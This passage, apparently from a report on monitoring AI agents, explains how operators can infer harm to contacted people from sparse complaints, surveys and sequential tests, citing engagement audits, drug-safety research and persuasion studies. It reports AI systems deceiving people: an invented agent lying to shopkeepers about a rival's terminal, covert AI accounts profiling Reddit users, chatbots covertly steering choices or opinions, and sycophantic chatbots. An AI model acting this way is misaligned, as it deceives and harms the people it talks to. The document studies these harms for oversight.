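Arguing with a post raises its score, as the taunt in the table shows, and two audits suggest that this affects what people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for people with the newest posts from the accounts they followed, and asked people what they thought of both. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more that attacked the other political side, and these posts made readers feel worse about that side. People did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them.

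The newer audit reached a similar conclusion by asking about values in general. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere had 715 American users of X fill in a questionnaire on what they value in life and install a browser extension that recorded both their recommended feed and their feed of followed accounts (IT之家, 2026, *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率*). X's algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with the users' values. The researchers suggest this happens because people reply to posts they dislike and the algorithm learns from the replies (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). The effect was stronger for Democrats (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*).

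One of the researchers, Ziv Epstein, describes these replies as fairly rare but intense. That fits the formula, in which raising the chance of a reply by a few percentage points can outweigh everything else. The explanation is still an inference, because the researchers could observe the feeds but could not run X with a different weight on replies. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told the press that X had since changed its algorithm and cut such recommendations to about a tenth. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that figure.

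A platform could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this and found fewer angry and partisan posts, but also a risk that people would see less from the other political side. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feed should favour. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the feeds matched their chosen values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

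Agents that contact strangers face a simple form of the same problem. Sales teams often judge outreach by how many people reply, and an agent that provokes angry corrections can have a high reply rate. By that measure, the two programmers who wrote to AI Village's agents at Christmas to object would have counted as two successes. An operator has to read the replies, or have software sort them, before counting them as positive or negative.

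### Unsubscribes as a delayed cost

Each notification a platform sends brings some people back to visit. But the platform loses future visits when someone gets tired of the notifications and turns them off for good. Counting only this week's visits misses most of that loss.

Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, built the cost into its calculation. Zhao, Narita and colleagues (2018), in *Notification Volume Control and Optimization System at Pinterest*, describe a system that decides how many notifications each person should get and takes into account the visits that Pinterest would lose in the long run if the person unsubscribed. A simplified version of the calculation for one extra notification is:

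value = extra visits now − (added chance of unsubscribing × visits lost afterwards)

Suppose that one more notification a week brings 0.02 extra visits per person and raises the chance of unsubscribing by 0.1 percentage points, and that someone who unsubscribes makes half a visit less each week. If Pinterest counts only the first week of lost visits, the notification adds 0.02 − 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0195 visits per person, so Pinterest should send it. If it counts a full year, each unsubscribe loses 26 visits and the net effect is 0.02 − 0.001 × 26 = −0.006 visits per person, so the notification reduces Pinterest's traffic even though 999 in 1,000 people don't unsubscribe because of it.

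Facebook's analytics team reported in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022) that it had tried sending some people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. These people used the app less than others at first, but more later. If the test had ended early, Facebook would have rejected the version that turned out better for the company and that its users also preferred. One plausible reason for the reversal is that people who get few notifications take time to learn that each one is worth opening.

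### What carries over to agents

An operator could borrow the idea of predicting reactions before contact by training a model on past emails and calls. The model would estimate how likely each draft is to draw a complaint, and the operator could hold back the riskiest drafts for a person to check. Unlike a complaint rate, this could protect the first recipient. But X bases its estimates on each reader's past behavior, and an agent writing to a stranger usually has no such history. The model can then learn only what people in general object to, so it will be better at spotting an insulting draft than at predicting that a particular widow doesn't want a call about her husband's pension.

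Agent operators also have far fewer people to measure. Google could detect a 2.44% fall in dislikes because its platform has billions of users. An operator would have to contact about 27 million people with each version of its agent to detect the same percentage fall from a complaint rate of 0.1%, with an 80% chance of finding it and a 5% risk of a false positive. With 100,000 people per version, it could reliably detect only a change of about 40% or more.

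The commercial reason for listening to users is the lesson that applies least to agents. Pinterest has a reason to limit its emails because it loses 26 visits when someone unsubscribes. An agent that emails a stranger once has hardly any later visits to lose, so the second term in the formula above is close to zero, and one more email looks worth sending however much it annoys people. Damage to the sender's reputation restores some of the penalty, but only when enough people report the mail. An operator who wants unsubscribes to restrain such an agent has to set a penalty for them as a matter of policy, because they won't show up in its sales figures.

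Even a platform with a strong reason to keep its users has to guard the signal against misuse. YouTube kept the dislike button but hid the public count after finding in an experiment that people who couldn't see the count were less likely to gang up on a video.

Random surveys may be the most useful method to borrow, since they don't depend on who chooses to complain. The agent in Section 3 that lies to shopkeepers about a rival's card terminal sent 100,000 emails and drew only 20 spam reports. Suppose that 2% of the shopkeepers believed the lie and bought a new terminal. A month later, the operator phones 500 of them at random, and 150 agree to talk. If those 150 are typical, about three will have bought a terminal because of the email, and there is a 95% chance of finding at least one. Meta's question about interests would not have revealed this, so the caller has to ask what people did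 after reading the email and whether what it told them was true.

The call is another unrequested contact, which is a reason to keep the sample small. It also reaches only people on the agent's contact list, which never included the rival's owner.

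## How much harm can be inferred from a few late and noisy reports?

Suppose an agent contacts 10,000 people a day and harms 1% of them. Of the people harmed, 5% report it, and 0.05% of the people not harmed also file a report. These figures are invented, but they produce a realistic complaint rate of about 0.1%, the level above which Gmail warns bulk senders. Now suppose the operator changes the agent's instructions, and the agent starts harming 2% of the people it contacts.

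| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 100 | 200 |
| Reports from harmed people | 5 | 10 |
| Reports from everyone else | 4.95 | 4.9 |
| All reports | 9.95 | 14.9 |

Harm has doubled, but reports have risen only by half, because the number of false alarms has hardly changed.

An operator who wants to know how many people the agent harms has to work backwards from the reports. Let N be the number of contacts, R the number of reports, h the share of contacts that cause harm, r the share of harmed people who report, and f the share of unharmed people who report. Then:

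R = N × [h × r + (1 − h) × f]

h = (R/N − f) / (r − f)

With the figures from before the change, h = (0.000995 − 0.0005) / (0.05 − 0.0005) = 0.01, or 1%. But the operator knows only R and N. If 2% of harmed people report instead of 5%, the same ten reports a day imply that the agent harms 2.5% of its contacts. If 10% report, it harms 0.5%. And if 0.1% of unharmed people report, false alarms alone could account for every report, and the agent might be harming nobody. The operator can therefore infer little about the level of harm from ten reports a day without some idea of r and f. A change in harm is easier to detect if r and f stay the same.

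### How long a doubling takes to show

The number of reports varies from day to day even when the agent's behaviour doesn't. When many people each have a small, independent chance of reporting, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A mean of 9.95 reports gives a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a day with 15 reports is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

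The operator can get a clearer signal by adding up several days. Over d days, the doubling produces 4.95 × d extra reports on average, while the standard deviation of the normal count is √(9.95 × d). The excess reaches three standard deviations when:

4.95 × d = 3 × √(9.95 × d), so d = 9 × 9.95 / 4.95² ≈ 3.7

That is about four days, during which the agent harms about 800 people, twice as many as it would have without the change. A four-day count that high would occur by chance only about one time in 400. But four days is the time the average count takes to reach the threshold, and an operator whose count runs below average will wait longer. To have a 90% chance of detecting the excess, the operator needs about nine days, and by then the agent has harmed 1,800 people.

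If the agent contacts 100 people a day, every number in the table is a hundredth as large and the same equation gives 365 days. The agent harms about 730 people in that year, nearly as many as the larger agent harms in four days. The operator needs about 36,500 contacts, however long they take to accumulate. If ten small agents share the same instructions, their operator can pool the reports and reach that number in five weeks.

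Now suppose that instead of reporting at once, harmed people take a week on average, with many reporting within days and a few after several weeks. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, then t days after the change the extra reports arrive at a fraction 1 − e^(−t/7) of their eventual daily rate, which is 63% after a week. The excess now takes about 13 days to reach three standard deviations, and the agent harms about 2,500 people in that time. The one-week average lag adds nine days to detection because ordinary reports keep adding noise while the extra ones are still on their way.

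Real lags can be far longer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news coverage, and found that reports came an average of 170 days after the incident.

### Checking every day

Ordinary significance tests are designed to be used once, so an operator who runs one every day to check for a rise in reports has a new chance of a false alarm each time. If the operator tests each day's reports separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix came to test repeatedly in this way because they wanted to catch faulty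 software early.

A cumulative-sum chart is one of the simplest methods designed for repeated checks. Each day the operator updates a running score C:

C today = max(0, C yesterday + reports today − k)

The score rises when reports exceed the reference value k, falls when they don't, and never drops below zero. The operator investigates when C passes a chosen limit. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard choice of k, where λ₀ is the normal daily average and λ₁ is the average that the operator wants to detect:

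k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀) = (14.9 − 9.95) / ln(14.9 / 9.95) ≈ 12.3

Here is an invented week in which harm doubles on day 4 and the limit is 10:

| Day | Reports | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 13 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 17 | 11.8 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 7, although no single day looks unusual. By an approximate calculation, a limit of 10 produces roughly one false alarm a year and detects the doubling after four or five days on average. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when a single day reaches 20 reports (three standard deviations above normal), takes about eight days.

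Vaccine monitors often check less frequently. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 studies that monitored vaccines this way, found that ten ran their tests weekly and five monthly. An operator who checks weekly can find out up to six days late that the evidence is strong enough, and in that time the invented agent harms up to 1,200 more people.

A cumulative-sum chart limits how often false alarms occur on average, so it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that false alarms can also cluster soon after monitoring begins, even when the average is good. Ramdas also analyses a class of running scores, called e-detectors, that limit this risk. As long as nothing has changed, the expected score whenever the operator stops is no higher than the expected number of time steps so far. If the operator raises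 an alarm when the score reaches b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b. With daily checks and b = 1,000, that chance is at most 3% over the first 30 days.

The operator also needs a reliable estimate of the normal rate. Heidema and colleagues tested how much this matters using cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries. They estimated each country's normal rate from three years of data and monitored cases for the next seven. Charts that treated these estimates as exact raised 26 alarms, and the team could find no published evidence of an outbreak for 12 of them. Charts that allowed for the uncertainty raised ten alarms, only one of which lacked such evidence, but they caught nine outbreaks, compared with 14 for the other charts.

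Charts are hardest to calibrate for agents with few contacts. At 100 contacts a day, the invented agent draws about one report every ten days. Heidema and colleagues simulated a rate that low and gave the chart 1,000 periods of past data to learn from, which is nearly three years if each period is a day. The average time between false alarms still varied by 44% (one standard deviation), depending on which 1,000 periods were used.

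Late reports can also interfere with the test. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that most sequential tests assume that data already tested will not change. An operator who assigns each complaint to the day of the original contact breaks this assumption, because last week's counts keep growing as late complaints come in. Assigning complaints to the day they arrive keeps the old counts fixed, but the complaints still arrive late.

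### Testing a new version against the old one

An operator who is about to change an agent's instructions can randomly assign half of all contacts to the new version and keep the other half on the old one, rather than rely on past data. If the two versions are equally harmful, each new report is equally likely to concern either version.

The operator starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.2 when a report concerns the new version and by 0.8 when a report concerns the old one. If the versions are equally harmful, the expected score stays at 1, because half of 1.2 plus half of 0.8 is 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the operator checks after every report for years. Tests with this guarantee are called anytime-valid.

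If the new version causes twice as much harm, it draws 60% of the reports, and the score typically grows by about 2% per report. It reaches 20 after about 150 reports, or 12 days. By then the new version has harmed about 1,200 people, 600 more than the old version would have. The test is slower than the cumulative-sum chart, but the operator doesn't need to know the normal rate. A holiday or a news story that makes everyone more likely to report won't trigger the test, because it affects both versions equally.

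Software companies call such a trial a canary test and usually start with a small share of users, which exposes fewer people but takes longer. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a test for these trials, where events such as errors arrive at a rate that rises and falls over time. An anytime-valid test may never end if the versions are equally good, so Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which ends the trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

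### Four explanations for fifteen reports

If reports rise from ten a day to fifteen, an operator without a control group can't tell from the increase alone whether the agent has become more harmful, because at least three other changes would produce the same increase.

| What changed | Contacts per day | People harmed per day | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent harms 2% of contacts instead of 1% | 10,000 | 200 | 14.9 |
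| Harmed people become twice as likely to report | 10,000 | 100 | 15.0 |
| Unharmed people become twice as likely to report | 10,000 | 100 | 14.9 |
| The agent contacts half as many people again | 15,000 | 150 | 14.9 |

The operator can check the last explanation from the complaint rate, which people outside the company usually can't calculate. Abraham and colleagues warn that public incident counts depend on the amount of use and people's readiness to report as well as the risk per use, so AI may appear to be getting more dangerous when it is only getting more common.

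Self-driving cars are a useful test because California requires companies to report both their collisions and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly collision reports with the incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. The news-based database was therefore a poor guide to when collisions were happening. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. That fall could easily be chance (p = 0.274), so it isn't good evidence that the cars became safer.

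Correcting incident counts for publicity is harder than correcting them for how much a system is used. Raw counts of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but Abraham and colleagues dated the rise to March 2022 after adjusting for Google searches and the availability of deepfake software. They measured availability by how many GitHub users had starred the main tools, which reflects interest in the software rather than how many fakes people made with it. The reliability of the earlier date therefore depends on how good a proxy the stars are.

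Better record-keeping can have the same effect as publicity. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of US vaccine monitoring that used two whooping cough vaccines whose risks researchers thought they knew. In the trial, the vaccine with the higher known risk of seizures appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had been rising over the years, most likely because clinics had got better at collecting data.

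An operator can measure this kind of bias by looking at outcomes that the agent can't have caused. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues did this for the 2009 swine flu vaccine in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023). They chose 93 conditions that the vaccine doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, and tested monthly whether each was more common after vaccination than in the previous year's records. Any alarm was therefore false, and they aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%.

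| Correction | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| For repeated checks only | 18.3% |
| For bias only | 10.8% |
| For both | 5.4% |

Correcting for bias helped more than correcting for repeated checks, but the choice of comparison mattered more than either correction. When Schuemie and colleagues instead compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks, the false alarm rate was 4.3% without any correction. An operator could run a similar check by counting complaints about something the agent doesn't control, such as late deliveries. If those also rise by half, people have probably just become more willing to complain.

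### Who reports and who doesn't

Medicine has the best evidence on how many harms go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so the share reported ranged from 2% to 18%. If the invented agent's operator knows only that r lies in that range, five genuine reports a day could mean from 28 to 250 people harmed a day.

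Serious side effects often went unreported too. In studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for more serious or severe reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national reporting programme. Many of those who failed to report were health professionals. These figures are only a rough guide for AI agents, because someone who receives a misleading email from an agent has less training in spotting harm but may have a reporting button in front of them.

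Reporting also differs between groups of people. This is hard to measure, because a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell the two apart using repeat reports of the same problem. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists. The reports that follow, until the city inspects it, show how quickly people in that area report such things:

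reporting rate = later reports / total time between first report and inspection

If ten fallen trees lie for 20 days each and draw 40 more reports in total, the rate is 40 / 200 = 0.2 reports per tree per day. A tree in that area would therefore lie for five days on average before anyone reported it.

Using this method on 223,416 requests about street trees in New York, they estimated the average delay before the first report:

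| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a pavement or sewer | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported hazards much sooner than hidden damage, but residents of Queens took about twice as long to report every type of problem. The gap between smaller neighbourhoods could be threefold. Areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. If complaints about agents follow a similar pattern, an operator who focuses on where complaints are most frequent will neglect the people who are slowest to complain.

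The method needs several people to encounter the same problem and report it independently, so it can't work for a phone call that only one person heard. It could work for an agent that sends the same false claim to thousands of shopkeepers, if the operator keeps duplicate complaints instead of deleting them as noise.

### Finding a group that the agent harms more

An agent may treat most people well and a few badly. If it misleads mainly older people, for example, the total number of reports may hardly change. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the population. The operator can define groups by anything it knows about every contact, such as age, region or the script the agent used.

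Suppose people over 70 make up 20% of an agent's contacts and 35% of its reports. They are over-represented by a factor of 35 / 20 = 1.75. Either the agent harms them more often, or they report more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harms:

ρ = P(report) / P(harm), for everyone

ρ(G) = P(report | G) / P(harm | G), for group G

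The relative risk of group G is P(harm | G) / P(harm). Replacing each probability of harm with the probability of a report divided by the matching ratio gives:

relative risk = [P(report | G) / P(report)] × [ρ / ρ(G)]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. Call the lowest value it could plausibly have β. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, the second bracket is at least 1/b. Therefore:

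relative risk ≥ β / b

In the example, β is 1.75. If the operator is confident that people over 70 produce at most 25% more reports per harm than average, b is 1.25. The relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the agent harms them at least 40% more often than the average contact. If they might produce 75% more reports per harm, the bound falls to 1 and the reports are no longer evidence that the agent harms them more often.

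The ratio counts false alarms as well as genuine reports. The agent at the start of this section draws about ten reports for every 100 people it harms, but only five of those reports come from harmed people. False alarms also make differences between groups look smaller. A small group that this agent harms at twice the average rate would be over-represented in the reports by a factor of only about 1.5.

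Dai and colleagues use anytime-valid tests to apply the comparison as reports come in. One works like the score that compared two versions of an agent, except that it adjusts the size of its multipliers based on the reports so far. Testing many groups gives more chances for a false alarm, so each group has to meet a higher threshold. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the higher threshold delayed detection only slightly.

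Dai and colleagues first tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021 and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. At a threshold of β = 2, the adaptive test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect it from individual cases, and an operator who doesn't know what kind of harm to look for would have many more possibilities to test.

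The second experiment used US mortgage applications from 2019 and counted applicants as harmed if a lender refused them despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated who would complain. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and ran each set-up 100 times. The table gives averages for the adaptive test.

| Who was likeliest to report | β = 1.2: reports needed | β = 1.2: true relative risk | β = 1.8: reports needed | β = 1.8: true relative risk |
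|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant reported | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The adaptive test usually found a group that lenders really had treated worse, even when many of the reports came from people who didn't meet the definition of harm. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. In one set-up it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, meaning their risk was hardly different from everyone else's.

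The threshold greatly affects the wait. At ten reports a day, 638 reports take about nine weeks, and 16,425 take four and a half years. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it as reports accumulate. But crossing a low threshold is weaker evidence, because it allows for only a small difference in how readily groups report. In the simulations, the most report-prone group produced between 1.4 and 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, so an operator who assumed a ratio of at most 1.25 would have been wrong about that group every time.

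The method also assumes that the operator knows each group's share of all contacts and that reports arrive independently. The second assumption fails if members of a group encourage each other to complain. The method can't detect a harm that falls on all groups equally, because each group's share of reports stays the same even if the harm doubles. An operator therefore also needs the cumulative-sum chart to track the total number of reports.

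### Asking a random sample

The operator can estimate the missing reporting rate by asking a random sample of contacts what happened to them. Drug researchers do something similar when they compare voluntary reports with an active search for side effects. For example, *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the two for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears, counting side effects per 10,000 daily doses.

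Suppose the invented agent's operator surveys 1,000 random contacts before the change in instructions, and all of them answer. Ten were harmed, so the estimated harm rate is 1%, or 100 people a day. The operator also reads the ten reports that arrive each day and finds that five are genuine, so the estimated reporting rate is 5 / 100 = 5%.

If 5% of harmed people report, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten harmed people reported the agent, so asking them is a poor way to count reports. The operator should use the survey to count harmed people and the complaint inbox to count reports.

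The estimate is rough because the sample includes only ten harmed people. The 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts the reporting rate between about 3% and 10%. If the operator surveys 10,000 people and finds 100 harmed, the range for the reporting rate narrows to between 4% and 6%.

People who don't answer can distort the result. Suppose the operator asks 3,000 people, of whom 30 were harmed, and harmed people are twice as likely to answer (60% against 30%). It hears from 18 harmed people and 891 others, and estimates a harm rate of 2% when the true rate is 1%. Its estimate of the reporting rate is then 2.5%, half the true rate. Weighting the answers, as Meta does with its video surveys, can't fix this unless the operator knows something about each contact that predicts both harm and willingness to answer. The operator can check for this bias by calling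 back some of the people who didn't reply.

For a small agent, the operator can also use a survey instead of complaints to detect a change. At 100 contacts a day, complaints take about a year to reveal that harm has doubled. If the operator already knows the normal harm rate, about 900 survey answers are enough to show the same three-standard-deviation excess, with 18 harmed people instead of the normal nine. If the operator surveys everyone the agent contacts and 30% answer without bias, it gets 30 answers a day and reaches 900 in a month. The agent harms about 60 people in that month, compared with 730 in a year of waiting for complaints.

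The survey finds only harms that people have noticed by the time they answer, and the reporting rate can change afterward. If a newspaper writes about the agent and harmed people become twice as likely to report, an operator still using the old rate of 5% will conclude that harm has doubled. A new survey would show that the agent is still harming 1% of the people it contacts.

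## Which harms draw no reaction, or a favourable one?

An operator can correct statistically for a low reporting rate, but not for a rate of zero. Some harms produce no complaints because the people affected can't see the harm, lose too little to bother complaining, or blame someone else. Other people enjoy what the agent is doing to them and may thank the operator for it.

### Harms that people cannot see

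From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind awards the commenter a "delta". According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models drafted 16 replies to each post and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. For some posts, a model first read the person's last 100 posts and comments to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content before it was posted.

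These personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, compared with 3% for human comments. That rate put them in the 99th percentile of the forum's users. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas in total. The team reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The protest began in late April 2025, after the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators alerted the forum's 3.8 million users and that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment". Critics objected that nobody on the forum had consented, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning.

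The disclosure changed only what people knew about the comments. Changing someone's mind isn't in itself a harm on a forum that exists for that purpose. The people who awarded deltas may have judged the arguments fairly, but they could not take the deception or the profiling into account because they didn't know about either.

Shoppers also fail to notice a lot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

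| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
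| Same as the third row, but hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Salvi and colleagues asked participants which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of their answers that were right, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Participants also rated the chatbots higher than the search page.

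The chatbots praised the sponsored books and either attached warnings to the others or described them flatly, but they rarely invented facts. Conversations with more of these warnings and flat descriptions were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. A reader can't easily tell that a chatbot has undersold a book they have never heard of. The book's author can't easily tell either, because they will never see the conversation in which they lost the sale.

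A bad bargain is hard to notice because people don't see the price they could have got. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it secretly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at random.

Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic could see Haiku's disadvantage because it had run the same market with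 different agents, which an ordinary buyer or seller can't do.

### Small losses spread over many people

Even a buyer who knew about the $2.45 overpayment would probably not complain, and that could be a sensible decision. But if an agent overpaid by that much on 100,000 purchases, its users would lose $245,000 in total.

Opinions can shift in the same way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 American voters who had already used the team's chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued covertly with 1,422 of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was instructed to argue against each person's existing view when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. The others used the same chatbot without those instructions, and 632 of them were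 assigned one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert arguments, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation. One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to make the arguments. Four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

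This suggests, reassuringly, that a quiet instruction has little effect on any one person. But if the 1-point estimate is right, a chatbot that followed such an instruction with 10 million people would change the position of 100,000 of them, and none of them could show that the chatbot was responsible.

Participants became slightly suspicious. On five-point scales, those with the covert chatbot agreed 0.13 points more that it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 points more that it felt biased. They were 0.13 points less willing to recommend it and 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. These differences were barely statistically significant. An operator would need answers from nearly a thousand people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and would still not know which users the chatbot had influenced.

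The suspicious participants still sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the chatbot as much. But the message count was a weak test, because Velez and colleagues paid all participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Without the money, some of the suspicious participants might have left.

### Harms that people welcome

People sometimes give high ratings to conversations that could leave them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

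Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Conversations with signs of this kind of harm had a much lower share of thumbs-ups than average. But the share stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users still held the beliefs, although some had lost money or damaged relationships because of them. Whether users give a thumbs-down therefore seems to depend on whether they have recognised the harm by the time they rate the conversation.

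These ratings can't show how the same person would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. An experiment that assigns answers at random can deal with both problems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

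| Participants' average rating | Effect of a chatbot that took their side |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher |

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of the participants who had received flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received critical ones.

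Nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The other two experiments avoided this problem by asking people to imagine disputes in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. In those experiments, flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 21% and 28%. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery.

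People complain about obvious flattery, as they did about the GPT-4o update. But participants in these experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that an answer came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence on them.

### Harms blamed on someone else

People harmed by an agent may blame someone or something else. A person who never gets an apology will be angry with the friend who didn't apologise, not with the friend's chatbot. The Philadelphia police would probably also have blamed a person if they had read the false tip. If an agent lies about an owner's card terminal, the owner may blame the lost orders on a cheaper competitor. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users who regretted sending a message told Claude that it had made them do stupid things, while others blamed themselves.

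In these cases, people may well complain, but to someone who can't connect the complaint with the agent. The complaint can still contain evidence of what the agent did. If shopkeepers believe the lie about the terminal, some of them will ask its maker about the failed security test. The maker knows the test never took place, and several calls repeating the same false detail would suggest a common source. The agent's operator would learn of those calls only if the maker had a way to report them.

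### Fraud reverses the signal

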